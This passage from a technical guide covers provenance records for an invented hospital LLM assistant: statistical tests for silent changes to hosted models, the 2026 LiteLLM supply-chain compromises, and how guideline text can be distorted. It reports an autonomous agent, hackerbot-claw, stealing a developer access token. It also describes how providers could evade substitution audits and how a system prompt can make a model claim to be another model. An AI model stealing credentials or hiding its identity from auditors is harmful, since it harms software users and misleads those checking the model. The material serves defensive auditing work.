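| Date last tested | 1 December 2026, with a link to the saved replies | Gives later tests something to compare with |
| Fallback | example-llm-small-2026-06-02, tested 3 December 2026 | Allows service to continue if the vendor withdraws the main model |

The temperature setting controls how much the model's replies vary. The maker should state each setting in its requests, even when it matches the vendor's default, because the vendor could change the default.

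The returned version string is useful but weak evidence. The vendor's software produces it, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to verify that the weights, filters and instructions in use are the ones the vendor tested. A product maker that wants independent evidence has to study the model's replies.

### How to test for a change without seeing the weights

An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so one changed reply shows very little. The maker needs to compare many replies from two dates, which it can do in five steps:

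1. Choose a fixed set of questions and save the full prompt for each, including the guideline passages. Otherwise a new guideline in the corpus could look like a new model.
2. Send every prompt several times on the day of clinical testing, and save the replies with the settings.
3. Send the same prompts with the same settings on a later date.
4. Measure how much the two sets of replies differ.
5. Calculate how often a difference that large would arise by chance if nothing had changed.

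Suppose the maker asks the invented assistant's model about the month-old clot ten times in August and ten times in December. It checks whether each reply includes NICE's condition that the patient have a low risk of bleeding. The condition appears in nine of the August replies and three of the December replies.

Two replies "match" if both include the condition or both omit it. Ten replies form 45 pairs. In August, 36 of the pairs match, or 0.80. In December, 24 match, or 0.53. Pairing each August reply with each December reply gives 100 pairs, of which 34 match, or 0.34. The difference between the two sets is:

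$$D = 0.80 + 0.53 - 2 \times 0.34 = 0.65$$

If nothing had changed, replies from different months would match about as often as replies from the same month, and $D$ would be close to zero. To test whether 0.65 could be due to chance, the maker regroups the 20 replies into two groups of ten in every possible way. Of the 184,756 ways, 3,652, or about 2%, give a difference at least as large. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the maker has reason to think the replies have changed.

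Small samples can hide a large change. With only four replies a month, a fall from three mentions to one would look alarming, but a difference that large would arise by chance 49% of the time. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At a 5% threshold, a weekly test of an unchanged model would give two or three a year. A 1% threshold would reduce that to about one every two years but would miss more real changes.

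Checking a reply for one clinical condition avoids flagging harmless rewording but misses errors elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the full text catches more changes, though many won't matter to a patient. The maker of the invented assistant could do both, using full-text comparison as an early warning and the clinical checks to decide what needs urgent attention.

### What the tests can detect

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a larger version of the calculation above to check whether hosting companies served Meta's open-weight Llama models unaltered. They asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, then compared the replies position by position. With an average of ten replies per passage, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model altered by quantization or by watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern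 to the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from full precision.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers can call a model) run by nine companies in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed as much as a different model's replies would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

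A difference in text doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of the difference and the gap in accuracy. For the invented assistant, an alarm would therefore be a reason to repeat the clinical tests, which would show whether its answers had become less safe.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a provider might avoid detection by mixing replies from a quantized copy of a model with replies from the original. When the copy supplied 20% of the replies, the test did no better than chance. Anthropic's routing fault affected 16% of requests at its worst, so a similar test might well have missed it, although the wrong servers may have changed the replies more than quantization does. A test could also miss such a fault because sticky routing might send all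 of the tester's requests to healthy servers.

Simpler checks did badly. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right about half the time at telling quantized models from the originals, which is no better than guessing. When asked what it was, a model revealed its family at best, and an instruction in the system prompt could make it claim to be another model. The original and quantized models scored almost the same on standard exam-style tests.

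Researchers have since developed more sensitive methods. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens and can detect a single step of further training, but many vendors don't reveal those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output text. It looks for prompts where the model is nearly equally likely to choose either of two tokens, since even a small change to the model can alter which one it chooses. It costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable text-only methods, which would make frequent checks affordable for a small company.

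Relay services, such as the one that passes ClinicBot's requests to GPT-4o, could also send requests to a different model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests for this substitution on 16 models and estimates the share of requests affected. According to *AgentProv* (2026), a relay or host that has not swapped the model can still fail such a test if its own system prompt changes the text enough. *AgentProv* instead compares the model's choices of software tools, which would not help with an assistant that only writes answers.

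*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, warns that a passed test covers only the sampled prompts and does not certify faithful service. Buyers of a closed model also usually have no independent copy to compare it with. So the maker of the invented assistant can show that the model has changed since August, but not that the August model was the one the vendor advertised.

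The vendor could provide stronger proof by turning on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running. Customers cannot turn it on themselves. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced a server's total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but by about 15% with one, so the loss seems acceptable for a busy service.

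Some contracts may restrict even the simple tests. Six of the nine vendors that Abraham and Bucknall studied had terms that ban benchmarking or could be read that way. Most of these terms concern competing products, and a hospital assistant probably isn't one, but Cohere's terms refer to "any other benchmarking". The maker should get written permission before it relies on regular testing.

### Would an open-weight model solve the problem?

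If the maker of the invented assistant downloaded an open-weight LLM, it could record the hash of the weights and keep using them after the vendor retired the model. The vendor could not change the weights through a remote update. This is an advantage for a product whose clinical tests take months.

The maker would then have to run the serving set-up, which means buying or renting hardware, choosing the precision, installing security updates, keeping enough capacity for busy periods and having a backup for failures. An update to the serving software could change the replies while the hash stayed the same. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to two open-weight models through various services and on their own machines, always choosing the most likely token. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from their own machines.

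A small company that runs its own model might also struggle to find a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug, which took specialists considerable effort to diagnose. But it would know when it had updated its software and could go back to the old version, whereas customers of a hosted model usually can't do either.

Some models are too large for most companies to run. Gao and colleagues cite Llama 3.1 405B, which most users have to rent from a host. Renting brings back the uncertainty about precision, filters and routing, and 11 endpoints failed their test. But because the weights are published, the product's maker could rent a large machine for a day, run the model itself and compare its replies with the host's.

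For the invented assistant, an open-weight model makes sense if the company can employ people to run it reliably at night and at weekends. Otherwise, a pinned hosted model with regular tests and a tested fallback is probably safer, because knowing a model's hash does little to help a ward when the server is down.

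## Recording open-source libraries, build tools and downloaded models

The maker of the invented assistant never sees the hosted model's weights, but it holds copies of the gateway library, the vector database and the embedding model. It can hash these files and keep them unchanged indefinitely. However, the files don't show how their developers built and published them. Attackers exploited this twice in 2026 to put malware into a widely used gateway library.

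### Why build tools go missing

The finished product includes the gateway library and its direct and transitive dependencies. Developers use build-time dependencies, such as a scanner that looks for known security flaws, before release but do not ship them with the product.

Software that generates a bill of materials usually reads the finished product or the list of packages the product installs. The scanner appears in neither, and it falls outside CISA's definition of a dependency because the product doesn't need it to operate. A company can therefore meet the official standard for an SBOM without naming any of its build tools, even though those tools often run on machines that hold the passwords for publishing new releases.

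### How attackers reached LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway library maintained by a company of the same name, does the same job as the gateway library in the invented assistant. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

The attack began in another project, an open-source security scanner called Trivy. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole an access token from Trivy's developers in late February. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some of the access survived. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner.

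LiteLLM's release process ran Trivy to check LiteLLM's own code for flaws. It fetched the newest version of Trivy every time and never checked a hash (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026, *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*). According to LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, the scan also shared an environment with the publishing steps, where long-lived passwords were available to any program (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). A malicious version of Trivy could read those passwords, and the attackers obtained a token for publishing to PyPI.

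At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers used the token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, contained a small file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware would run on a computer that had the package installed even if no program used it. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and keys for model vendors' services, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

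In the invented assistant, a thief with the vendor key could run up the company's bill, but one with the database password could do more harm by altering a dosing protocol in the corpus.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) describes how one of the company's engineers discovered malware in version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM. At 10:58 his code editor started a plug-in that depended on LiteLLM, which installed the infected version. Because of a bug, each copy of Python that the malware started then started another, until about 11,000 processes had frozen his laptop. He restarted it and investigated with Claude Code, which at first attributed the freeze to a runaway Claude Code session. By 11:40 they had found the malicious file. At 11:58 the engineer downloaded a fresh copy of the package in an isolated environment, confirmed that it was infected and emailed PyPI, which later quarantined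 the package so that nobody else could install it.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

Published figures differ widely on how long the releases stayed online. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, which would put the quarantine at about 11:19. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes, or until about 13:11. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) and NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) both put the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload.

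The malware was very likely available for longer than 40 minutes. FutureSearch's engineer could still download it at 11:58, which was 79 minutes after the first upload. He sent his email at that time, which is also when PyPI received its first report.

The download counts are also consistent with a later quarantine. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, written the next day, put the quarantine at 11:25 and counted 46,996 downloads up to then. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) counted 102,293 downloads of one malicious version and 16,846 of the other over the whole period. The total of 119,139 matches PyPI's figure of over 119,000 and means that about 72,000 downloads came after 11:25. The 40-minute figure was probably an early estimate that others repeated. GitGuardian (2026) still used it in August.

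PyPI used its own figures to estimate how many installations had accepted whatever version was newest. It took the normal rate as about 1,700 installs a minute, which is roughly the middle of the range that 15 to 20 million a week implies. The malicious releases were online for 152 minutes:

$$\frac{119{,}000}{152} \approx 783 \text{ per minute} \qquad \frac{783}{1{,}700} \approx 0.46$$

About 46% of installs therefore fetched a malicious version, and PyPI puts the share at 40 to 50%. The shorter period, 40 minutes, is less likely because 119,000 downloads in that time would be nearly 3,000 a minute, far more than LiteLLM's normal rate for all versions together.

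The estimate is rough. PyPI averaged downloads over a whole week, but the attack happened on a Tuesday during European working hours, when the normal rate may be higher, which would make the true share lower. The number of downloads also isn't the number of companies, since one automated build system can download the same package many times a day.

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. That is higher than PyPI's share of installs, probably because a company can use such a package and still pin LiteLLM to a specific version itself.

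### What a bill of materials would have found

Suppose the invented assistant had used LiteLLM, and version 1.82.8 had reached the hospital. *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) reproduces the public advisory, which lists the two affected versions and the package's standard identifier, pkg:pypi/litellm. A hospital with bills of materials for forty products could have searched them all for that identifier within minutes. The search would also have found LiteLLM in products whose makers never chose it. SOCRadar names several popular AI frameworks, including DSPy and CrewAI, that could install it as a dependency.

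The search would have missed the product developers' computers. The FutureSearch engineer's own project used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and allowed only versions below 1.77.3, so its bill of materials would have shown a safe version while malware was running on his laptop. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) advises companies to check every server, container, build job and developer workstation for the bad versions.

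Old bills are also useful. If the maker of the invented assistant had built one test release at noon on 24 March and another the next day, the second could have contained a clean version of LiteLLM, so only the first release's bill would have shown that the build machine's passwords needed replacing.

A bill of materials for the finished LiteLLM package would not have listed the Trivy scanner. This was a serious gap, because Trivy seems to have exposed far more organisations than LiteLLM did. In August, SOCRadar analysed records of data stolen in the wider campaign and found that 2,085 of 2,188 organisations (95%) first appeared before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious scanner's release.

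The maker of the invented assistant can fill the gap with a separate build record. CycloneDX has a "formulation" section for describing how a product was made, and SPDX has a build profile. The record should give the version and hash of each tool that ran, because "latest" could refer to a different program the next day. A list of the passwords each tool could reach would also help the company know which ones to replace after an attack. The company should keep that list private, because an attacker could use it too.

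SOCRadar's records and the other published lists are not counts of victims. The Hacker News (2026) makes this point about a dataset from the security company CloudSEK, which links about 434,000 captured files to more than 2,500 organisations. A file in the dataset shows potential exposure, but not that anyone used a password from it. The damage went further in at least one case. SOCRadar cites an assessment by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, that attackers got into a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy stage and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

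There is much less evidence about healthcare. NHS England issued an alert about LiteLLM. Datadog's list of compromised JavaScript packages includes one published under the name of Virta Health, an American diabetes-care company, and SOCRadar's list of potentially exposed organisations includes the drug maker Regeneron. None of these sources confirms that the malware affected a clinical product or reached patients' data. Many of the stolen files don't name a company, according to GitGuardian, so a health company that isn't on the lists may still have been affected.

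### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers got through again on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone at LiteLLM had put in a public repository in May. GitGuardian explains that the team deleted the file about three hours later but never revoked the key, so it still worked in October.

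The attacker used the key to reach an internal service and, through it, the GitHub token of someone who controlled all of LiteLLM's code, then stole tokens from two more maintainers. The attacker needed only one token to override the project's protections and build a release from a lookalike repository, and a second to approve it. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) acknowledge in *What we are changing after October 21* that LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware.

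The release, 1.107.0, stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

LiteLLM's official container image is a package that holds the program together with everything it needs to run. In March, after the first attack, LiteLLM reported that users of the image were safe because it installed fixed versions of its dependencies. In the second attack, in October, the attacker also published malicious images, and customers who asked for the image labelled "latest" could receive one. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that all earlier versions and the private release for enterprise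 customers were safe.

### What each safeguard stops and what it costs

A lock file gives the exact version and hash of every package to be installed. An entry for the invented gateway library might look like this, with the hash shortened:

```text
example-gateway==3.4.1 \
    --hash=sha256:9f2c...41ae
```

The installer rejects a downloaded file if its hash differs from the recorded one. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common command for listing installed packages, records only names and versions. The attack on Trivy shows why names and versions are not enough. Datadog reports that the attackers redirected 76 of 77 version labels on a Trivy add-on for GitHub to malicious code, so developers who had chosen an old version by its label could still get the malware.

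A lock file from before 24 March would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases. But if the maker of the invented assistant had updated its lock file that morning, the file would have recorded the malware's hash, and every later check would have passed. Snyk makes the same point about hash checks in general, which found no mismatch because the attackers had published with genuine credentials. Lock files also delay security fixes until someone updates the files. They protect only the company that uses them, because people who install that company's own library will resolve its dependencies afresh.

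A waiting period reduces the risk of installing a malicious release during an update. PyPI gives the example of setting the installer to ignore releases less than three days old. That setting would have excluded the malicious LiteLLM releases in both March and October, and those of another package, telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes. A waiting period also delays urgent fixes, although some update tools exempt them.

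Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the malware first. In March that happened quickly because the malware crashed people's computers, and SOCRadar expects it would otherwise have run for considerably longer. Still, a three-day wait would delay the maker of the invented assistant very little, since it already has to test a new library release before doctors use it.

The other safeguards depend more on the supplier. PyPI's "Trusted Publishers" system replaces a long-lived publishing password with a credential that works only briefly and only for an approved build service. The system supports GitHub, GitLab and two other services, but not CircleCI, which LiteLLM was using in March, so adopting it meant moving the publishing step to a supported service. FutureSearch argued that this would have prevented the March attack because the attackers would have had to take over the build process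 instead of stealing a token, but an attacker did take over the build process in October.

A signed build statement, also called an attestation, records the source code and build process that produced a file, and its signature reveals any later edit. Neither March release matched a version in LiteLLM's public code, so a customer who required a valid statement would have rejected both. But LiteLLM had not yet adopted these statements, so that customer would also have had to reject LiteLLM's genuine releases.

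In October the signature came from LiteLLM's real pipeline. A statement naming the lookalike repository might have exposed the attack, but only to customers who compared that repository's address with the correct one. A valid signature would have falsely reassured most customers.

Lock files and a waiting period seem the best place for a small company to start, since it can adopt both without anyone's permission. It should also run scanners and tests on machines that hold no publishing passwords. This separation, which Dholakia and Jaff planned after March, would have left the malicious scanner with much less to steal, even if no one had noticed it.

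### Telling customers whether a product is affected

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes another attack, in May 2026, in which criminals published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the French company Mistral AI's own package for calling its models. Mistral had never released that version. On Linux computers, the malware started when a program loaded the package, then downloaded a credential stealer whose name resembled that of a popular machine-learning library.

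LiteLLM can call Mistral's models, but it told customers that it was not affected, because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs or loads the mistralai package. The notice gave customers a status and a reason they could check. Without it, a hospital that read the news might reasonably have worried about any product that used Mistral's models.

The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) puts the same information in a form that software can read. A VEX statement links a product version to a known vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. If the status is "not affected", the supplier also gives a reason, for example that the product doesn't contain the component or never runs the faulty code. A hospital's software can then match the statement to the product's bill of materials and drop false alarms.

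Someone has to investigate before making that claim, and the reason given for it can be hard to get right. A company that had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 without using it could not say that the faulty code never ran, because Python ran it at start-up. HiddenLayer found that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module, but the advisory that Schaumann reproduces warns that loading any part of the package was enough. "Under investigation" would have been the accurate status until the company had checked its own systems.

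A VEX statement also covers only the product. The maker of the invented assistant could truthfully report in March that its released product was not affected, even if a thief had taken passwords from a developer's laptop. After an attack of this kind, the hospital should therefore also ask whether any machine that builds or maintains the product installed the bad version.

### Downloaded model files

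The embedding model raises some of the same problems as a library, and a few others. The maker of the invented assistant downloads it from a public model-sharing site where anyone can open an account.

A downloaded model's file format matters because loading some formats can run code. Developers have often shared models as "pickle" files, which use Python's built-in format for saving data and can contain instructions that run when the file is loaded. A newer format, safetensors, holds only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so loading it runs no code. Some models in that format still come with separate Python programs that the product's maker has to run to use them. Those programs belong in the record and need the same review as any other software.

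A model can also be harmful without containing ordinary malware. HiddenLayer describes a backdoor in a model's calculations that can intercept and alter the model's requests to other software while the conversation looks normal. An embedding model makes no such requests, but an altered one could rank a particular guideline lower in the search results. No file format prevents this, so the maker has to test what the search returns.

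A model's address on a sharing site usually combines the account name and the model name. If the developer closes the account and the site lets someone else register its name, that person can upload a different model at the old address. A product that fetches the model by name whenever it starts would then load the replacement. Recording the exact revision and hash prevents this, and keeping a local copy keeps the product working if the original disappears.

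A downloaded model's ancestry is the hardest thing to establish. Further training, quantization and conversion to another format all change a model's hash completely, so comparing hashes will not show that one model came from another. The product's maker usually has to rely on what the uploader declares. If both models are public, the maker can also compare their weights, which often remain similar after light fine-tuning. A close match is good evidence of a relationship, but a poor match doesn't rule one out.

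The maker of the invented assistant could add these entries to its record of the embedding model:

| Field | Entry for the invented embedding model | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Repository and revision | example-lab/example-embed, revision 4b7d...e210 | Identifies one fixed set of files, whoever owns the name later |
| File format | Safetensors | Shows that loading the weights runs no code |
| Extra code | None | Any program listed here would need a review |
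| Hashes | One each for the weights, tokenizer and settings files | Reveals a change in any file |
| Parent model | example-base 1.3, declared by the developer, not checked | Connects the model to warnings about its parent |
| Changes since the parent | Fine-tuned on medical abstracts; training data unknown | Shows what else could have introduced a fault |
| Local copy | Company storage, saved 1 December 2026 | Allows the maker to rebuild the product without the site |

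The tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads, needs its own hash because it is often stored in a separate file. If someone replaced that file, the model could turn the doctor's question into a different list of numbers and retrieve the wrong passages, even though the hash of the weights still matched.

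## Recording where guidelines and protocols come from

The maker of the invented assistant can hash a guideline as easily as a software library, but the hash doesn't record who recommended a dose, in which edition or for which patients. A doctor who reads the dose on the screen needs to know all three. The doctor never sees the file that the maker downloaded. Software extracts its text, splits it into passages and indexes them, and any of those steps can change the advice.

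In another invented example, a national institute publishes EG41, a guideline on blood clots. Recommendation 2.3 of edition 3 covers an invented blood thinner, examplaban:

> Offer examplaban 10 mg twice a day for 7 days, then 5 mg twice a day. Do not offer it to adults with a creatinine clearance below 15 ml/min.

Creatinine clearance measures how well the kidneys work. On 16 November 2026 the institute publishes edition 4, which raises the limit from 15 to 30 and changes nothing else. A patient with a clearance of 25 could have the drug under edition 3 but should not have it under edition 4.

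### One record for the corpus or one for each recommendation

The maker has to decide how much text each entry in its records covers, which determines what the hospital can find when recommendation 2.3 changes. The table is based on an assumed corpus of 10,195 passages, the same size as Lewis and colleagues', with about 34 passages per guideline.

| Unit of record | Example of an entry | What the hospital can find after the change |
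|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | Corpus release 2026-11-02 | The release is older than edition 4, so any of 10,195 passages could be out of date |
| Guideline | EG41, edition 3 | Products that hold edition 3, its 34 or so passages, and all answers that cited it |
| Recommendation | EG41, edition 3, recommendation 2.3 | The passages, local protocols and answers that rely on the changed advice |
| Retrieved passage | Passage 7940 of release 2026-11-02 | The exact words that the model received for each answer |

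A record of the whole corpus helps the maker repeat a test, because it shows everything the search could have found, but it is nearly useless for tracing a change. With an entry for each guideline, the hospital can at least ask which products still hold edition 3. But if the assistant cited EG41 in 400 answers between the publication of edition 4 and the maker's next update, and only 14 used recommendation 2.3, someone would have to read all 400 to find those 14.

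A passage record preserves what the model received, which matters when a doctor disputes an answer. But the maker's software splits the text into passages, and if the maker changes the splitting rules, the old passage numbers no longer match the new passages. One passage may also contain two recommendations, or only part of one.

The recommendation therefore seems the best main unit to record. Guideline committees revise recommendations, clinicians cite them and hospitals adapt them. Some data standards are also organised around recommendations. *Clinical Practice Guidelines (CPG) on EBMonFHIR* defines a guideline as a composition of individual recommendations. HL7, an organisation that develops standards for exchanging health data, is drafting a third version of its *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, in which a team turns one selected recommendation into a package that software can use.

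Using individual recommendations as the unit of record has two weaknesses. Their numbers can shift between editions, so each entry needs a link to the recommendation it replaced. Their meaning can also change while their words stay the same. If the institute rewrote its definition of "high risk of bleeding", the meaning of every recommendation that used the phrase would change without changing its hash. The maker should therefore link each recommendation to the definitions and tables it relies on.

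For the hypothetical assistant, the AI bill of materials could list the guidelines, a linked corpus record could list the recommendations, and the answer log could identify the passages used in each answer. This would keep the bill short enough for a person to read, while still letting an investigator follow the links to a single sentence.

### Entities, activities and agents

A provenance record documents where an item came from and who changed it, how and when. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a general model for such records called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines the model using three types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's work, and can be a person,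 an organisation or a program.

The maker could record how it turned the PDF of edition 4 into plain text like this, using PROV's own notation with invented names and shortened hashes:

```text
entity(ex:EG41-ed4-pdf,  [ex:sha256="31af...77c0"])
entity(ex:EG41-ed4-text, [ex:sha256="c58e...0b12"])
entity(ex:settings-12)
activity(ex:extract-412, 2026-12-01T09:14:00, 2026-12-01T09:15:10)
agent(ex:pdf-tool-6.2)
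agent(ex:product-maker)
used(ex:extract-412, ex:EG41-ed4-pdf, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:EG41-ed4-text, ex:extract-412, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:EG41-ed4-text, ex:EG41-ed4-pdf)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:extract-412, ex:pdf-tool-6.2, ex:settings-12)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:pdf-tool-6.2, ex:product-maker)
```

The extraction used the PDF and generated the text. The settings file appears as the tool's plan, PROV's term for a set of intended steps, because the same tool with other settings might produce different text. The last line records delegation, which means that the tool did the work but the product maker keeps some of the responsibility for the result.

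Since an entity has fixed aspects, editions 3 and 4 of EG41 are two entities, and edition 4 is a revision of edition 3. Moreau and Missier similarly treat a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as different entities. If the maker kept one entry called "EG41" and overwrote its date at each update, it could no longer tell which edition an answer from last month was based on.

Derivation needs more care. Moreau and Missier would not usually call a painting a derivation of paint that the artist mixed but never applied. Similarly, the invented assistant may send three passages to the model and get back an answer that depends on only one. The maker can log that the model received all three, but can't tell from the log alone which of them influenced the answer. A citation with a matching quote is better evidence of influence.

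A provenance record can also be wrong. According to the documentation for prov, a Python library for writing PROV records, PROV captures someone's account of what happened, and two people can validly record conflicting accounts. If the hospital's log shows that edition 4 arrived on 3 December and the maker's log shows 1 December, PROV can hold both dates, but someone has to find out which is right.

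### The fields a guideline needs

HL7's main standard for health data, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), divides data into "resources", which are structured records of things such as a patient, a lab result or a care plan. HL7 also defines descriptive fields for "knowledge artifacts", its term for clinical knowledge in a form that software can share. The published version of HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2024) is intended for turning guidelines into rules that a computer can run. The maker doesn't have to do this, because FHIR's general container, the Library resource, can hold knowledge in other forms.

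These fields cover most of what the maker needs to record. HL7's draft *RecommendationRating Profile* provides a separate format for a recommendation's strength, its direction (for or against) and the certainty of the evidence.

| Field | Invented entry for recommendation 2.3 | Where FHIR holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | The invented national institute | publisher |
| Identifier | EG41, recommendation 2.3 | url and identifier |
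| Version | Edition 4 | version |
| Publication or latest change | 16 November 2026 | date |
| Approval | 9 November 2026 | approvalDate |
| Last review | 9 November 2026 | lastReviewDate |
| Effective period | From 16 November 2026; no end date | effectivePeriod |
| Population | Adults with a clot in a deep vein | useContext |
| Country | England | jurisdiction |
| Strength | Strong | RecommendationRating profile (draft) |
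| What it replaces | Recommendation 2.3 of edition 3 | relatedArtifact, marked "predecessor" |
| Licence | Agreement 0093, UK only, to 30 June 2028 | copyright |
| Place and date of retrieval | Institute's website, 1 December 2026 | Not in the list; use the provenance record |
| Hash | 31af...77c0 | Not in the list; use the provenance record |

A guideline's approval date, last review date and general date are easy to confuse. HL7 explains that a publisher approves an artifact once and reviews it periodically afterwards, and that the general date can be later than the approval date because of minor corrections. If a publisher fixed a spelling mistake in a guideline it last reviewed in 2019, an assistant that displayed only the latest date would make the guideline look new. Doctors should also see the date of the last review, which the G7 dataset cluster leaves out.

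HL7's *Canonical Resource Management Infrastructure Implementation Guide* requires artifacts to state a version and recommends a software-style number such as 4.0.0. The maker could add such a number but should also keep the institute's own label, because a pharmacist who reads a warning about "edition 3" will search for those words.

People who catalogue guidelines wanted several of these fields long before LLMs. The *Template of Guideline Attributes*, which the US National Guideline Clearinghouse used for its summaries, covers whether a guideline updates an earlier one and whether another update is in progress. According to *Decision support interventions* (2025), US certification rules later required health record software to support certain details about tools based on guidelines, including a citation, release and revision dates, the source of funding for the technical work, and the name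 of the developer that translated the guideline into a tool. A hospital that finds a wrong dose needs the names of both the issuing body and the developer, because either could have made the mistake.

The US government has since cut the equivalent requirements for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a rule finalised in October will, on 28 December, end the duty to provide 31 "source attributes" for these tools. Officials argued that clinicians rarely opened this information during care. Nonalgorithmic replies that the main readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Both points seem right, and they suggest dividing the invented assistant's fields by reader. Doctors should see the issuer, edition, review date and population beside the answer, while the hashes and retrieval dates can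 stay in a record for investigators.

### How the advice can change while the file stays the same

The assistant can give a wrong dose even if the maker's copy of edition 4 exactly matches the published text. The errors below are hypothetical, and each could happen without an attacker.

A PDF fixes where characters sit on a page but may not preserve their reading order. Suppose the institute prints a superscript 1 after the "5" in "5 mg" to point to a footnote. An extraction tool that treats the superscript as ordinary text would produce "51 mg". It might also move the footnote, which contains an exception for pregnancy, far from the recommendation.

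Tables cause other errors. In a dosing table, the columns might run from severe to mild kidney disease, with an empty cell under "severe" because those patients should not have the drug. If the tool skips empty cells, every dose in the row moves one column to the left, and the dose for moderate disease appears under "severe".

Splitting the guideline into passages could separate the first sentence of recommendation 2.3 from the rest. The next passage would begin "Do not offer it to adults" without naming the drug, so a search for examplaban might return the dose and miss the exception. Splitting at headings makes this less likely, though a long section may still need a split in the middle.

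If the maker sold the assistant in Germany, it might translate the guidelines first. A dose of five thousand units would appear as "5,000" in an English guideline, but German uses the comma as a decimal point. If the translation kept the figure unchanged, a German doctor would read it as 5 units. A program comparing the digits in the two versions would find no difference.

The maker might also use an LLM to shorten passages before storing them. The summary "Examplaban 10 mg twice daily for a week, then 5 mg twice daily" gives the dose accurately but leaves out the kidney limit. A summary can also make advice stronger by changing "consider" to "give".

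Embedding affects whether the search finds a passage, though it doesn't change the words. Embedding models accept a limited amount of text, and some software drops any excess without warning. If the kidney limit is at the end of a long passage, a question about kidney function may not match that passage. At the last step, a faulty indexing job might add edition 4 without deleting edition 3, leaving two contradictory limits in the database.

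For every step, the maker should log the hashes of the input and output, the tool's version and settings, the time and the person responsible. Some steps need more:

| Step | What else to log |
|---|---|
| PDF extraction | The page and position of each piece of text, and any warnings from the tool |
| Table handling | The table with its row and column headings, and the number of cells, including empty ones |
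| Splitting | The cutting rules, where each passage starts and ends, and which recommendations it contains |
| Translation | Both texts, the translator or model, the number format and the clinical reviewer |
| Summarising | The full original, the model version, the prompt and the clinical reviewer |
| Embedding | The model's revision and hash, its length limit, and any passages that exceeded it |
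| Indexing | The passages added, replaced and removed, and the resulting corpus release |

If a pharmacist notices "51 mg" in an answer, the maker can compare the text stored after each step and see that the figure first appears after extraction. The maker can then search for other passages that the same version of the extraction tool produced with the same settings. Without the log, the maker would have to reread the whole corpus.

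The log doesn't prove that any passage is correct. Using fewer steps leaves fewer places for errors to enter. For example, a publisher's feed of structured text makes PDF extraction unnecessary, and a product that stores the original paragraphs doesn't depend on summaries.

### Hospital protocols

For local protocols, the hospital has to supply the information that a national institute would normally publish. The invented hospital's protocol for starting examplaban, P-17, uses a kidney limit of 15, which matched EG41 until edition 4 came out.

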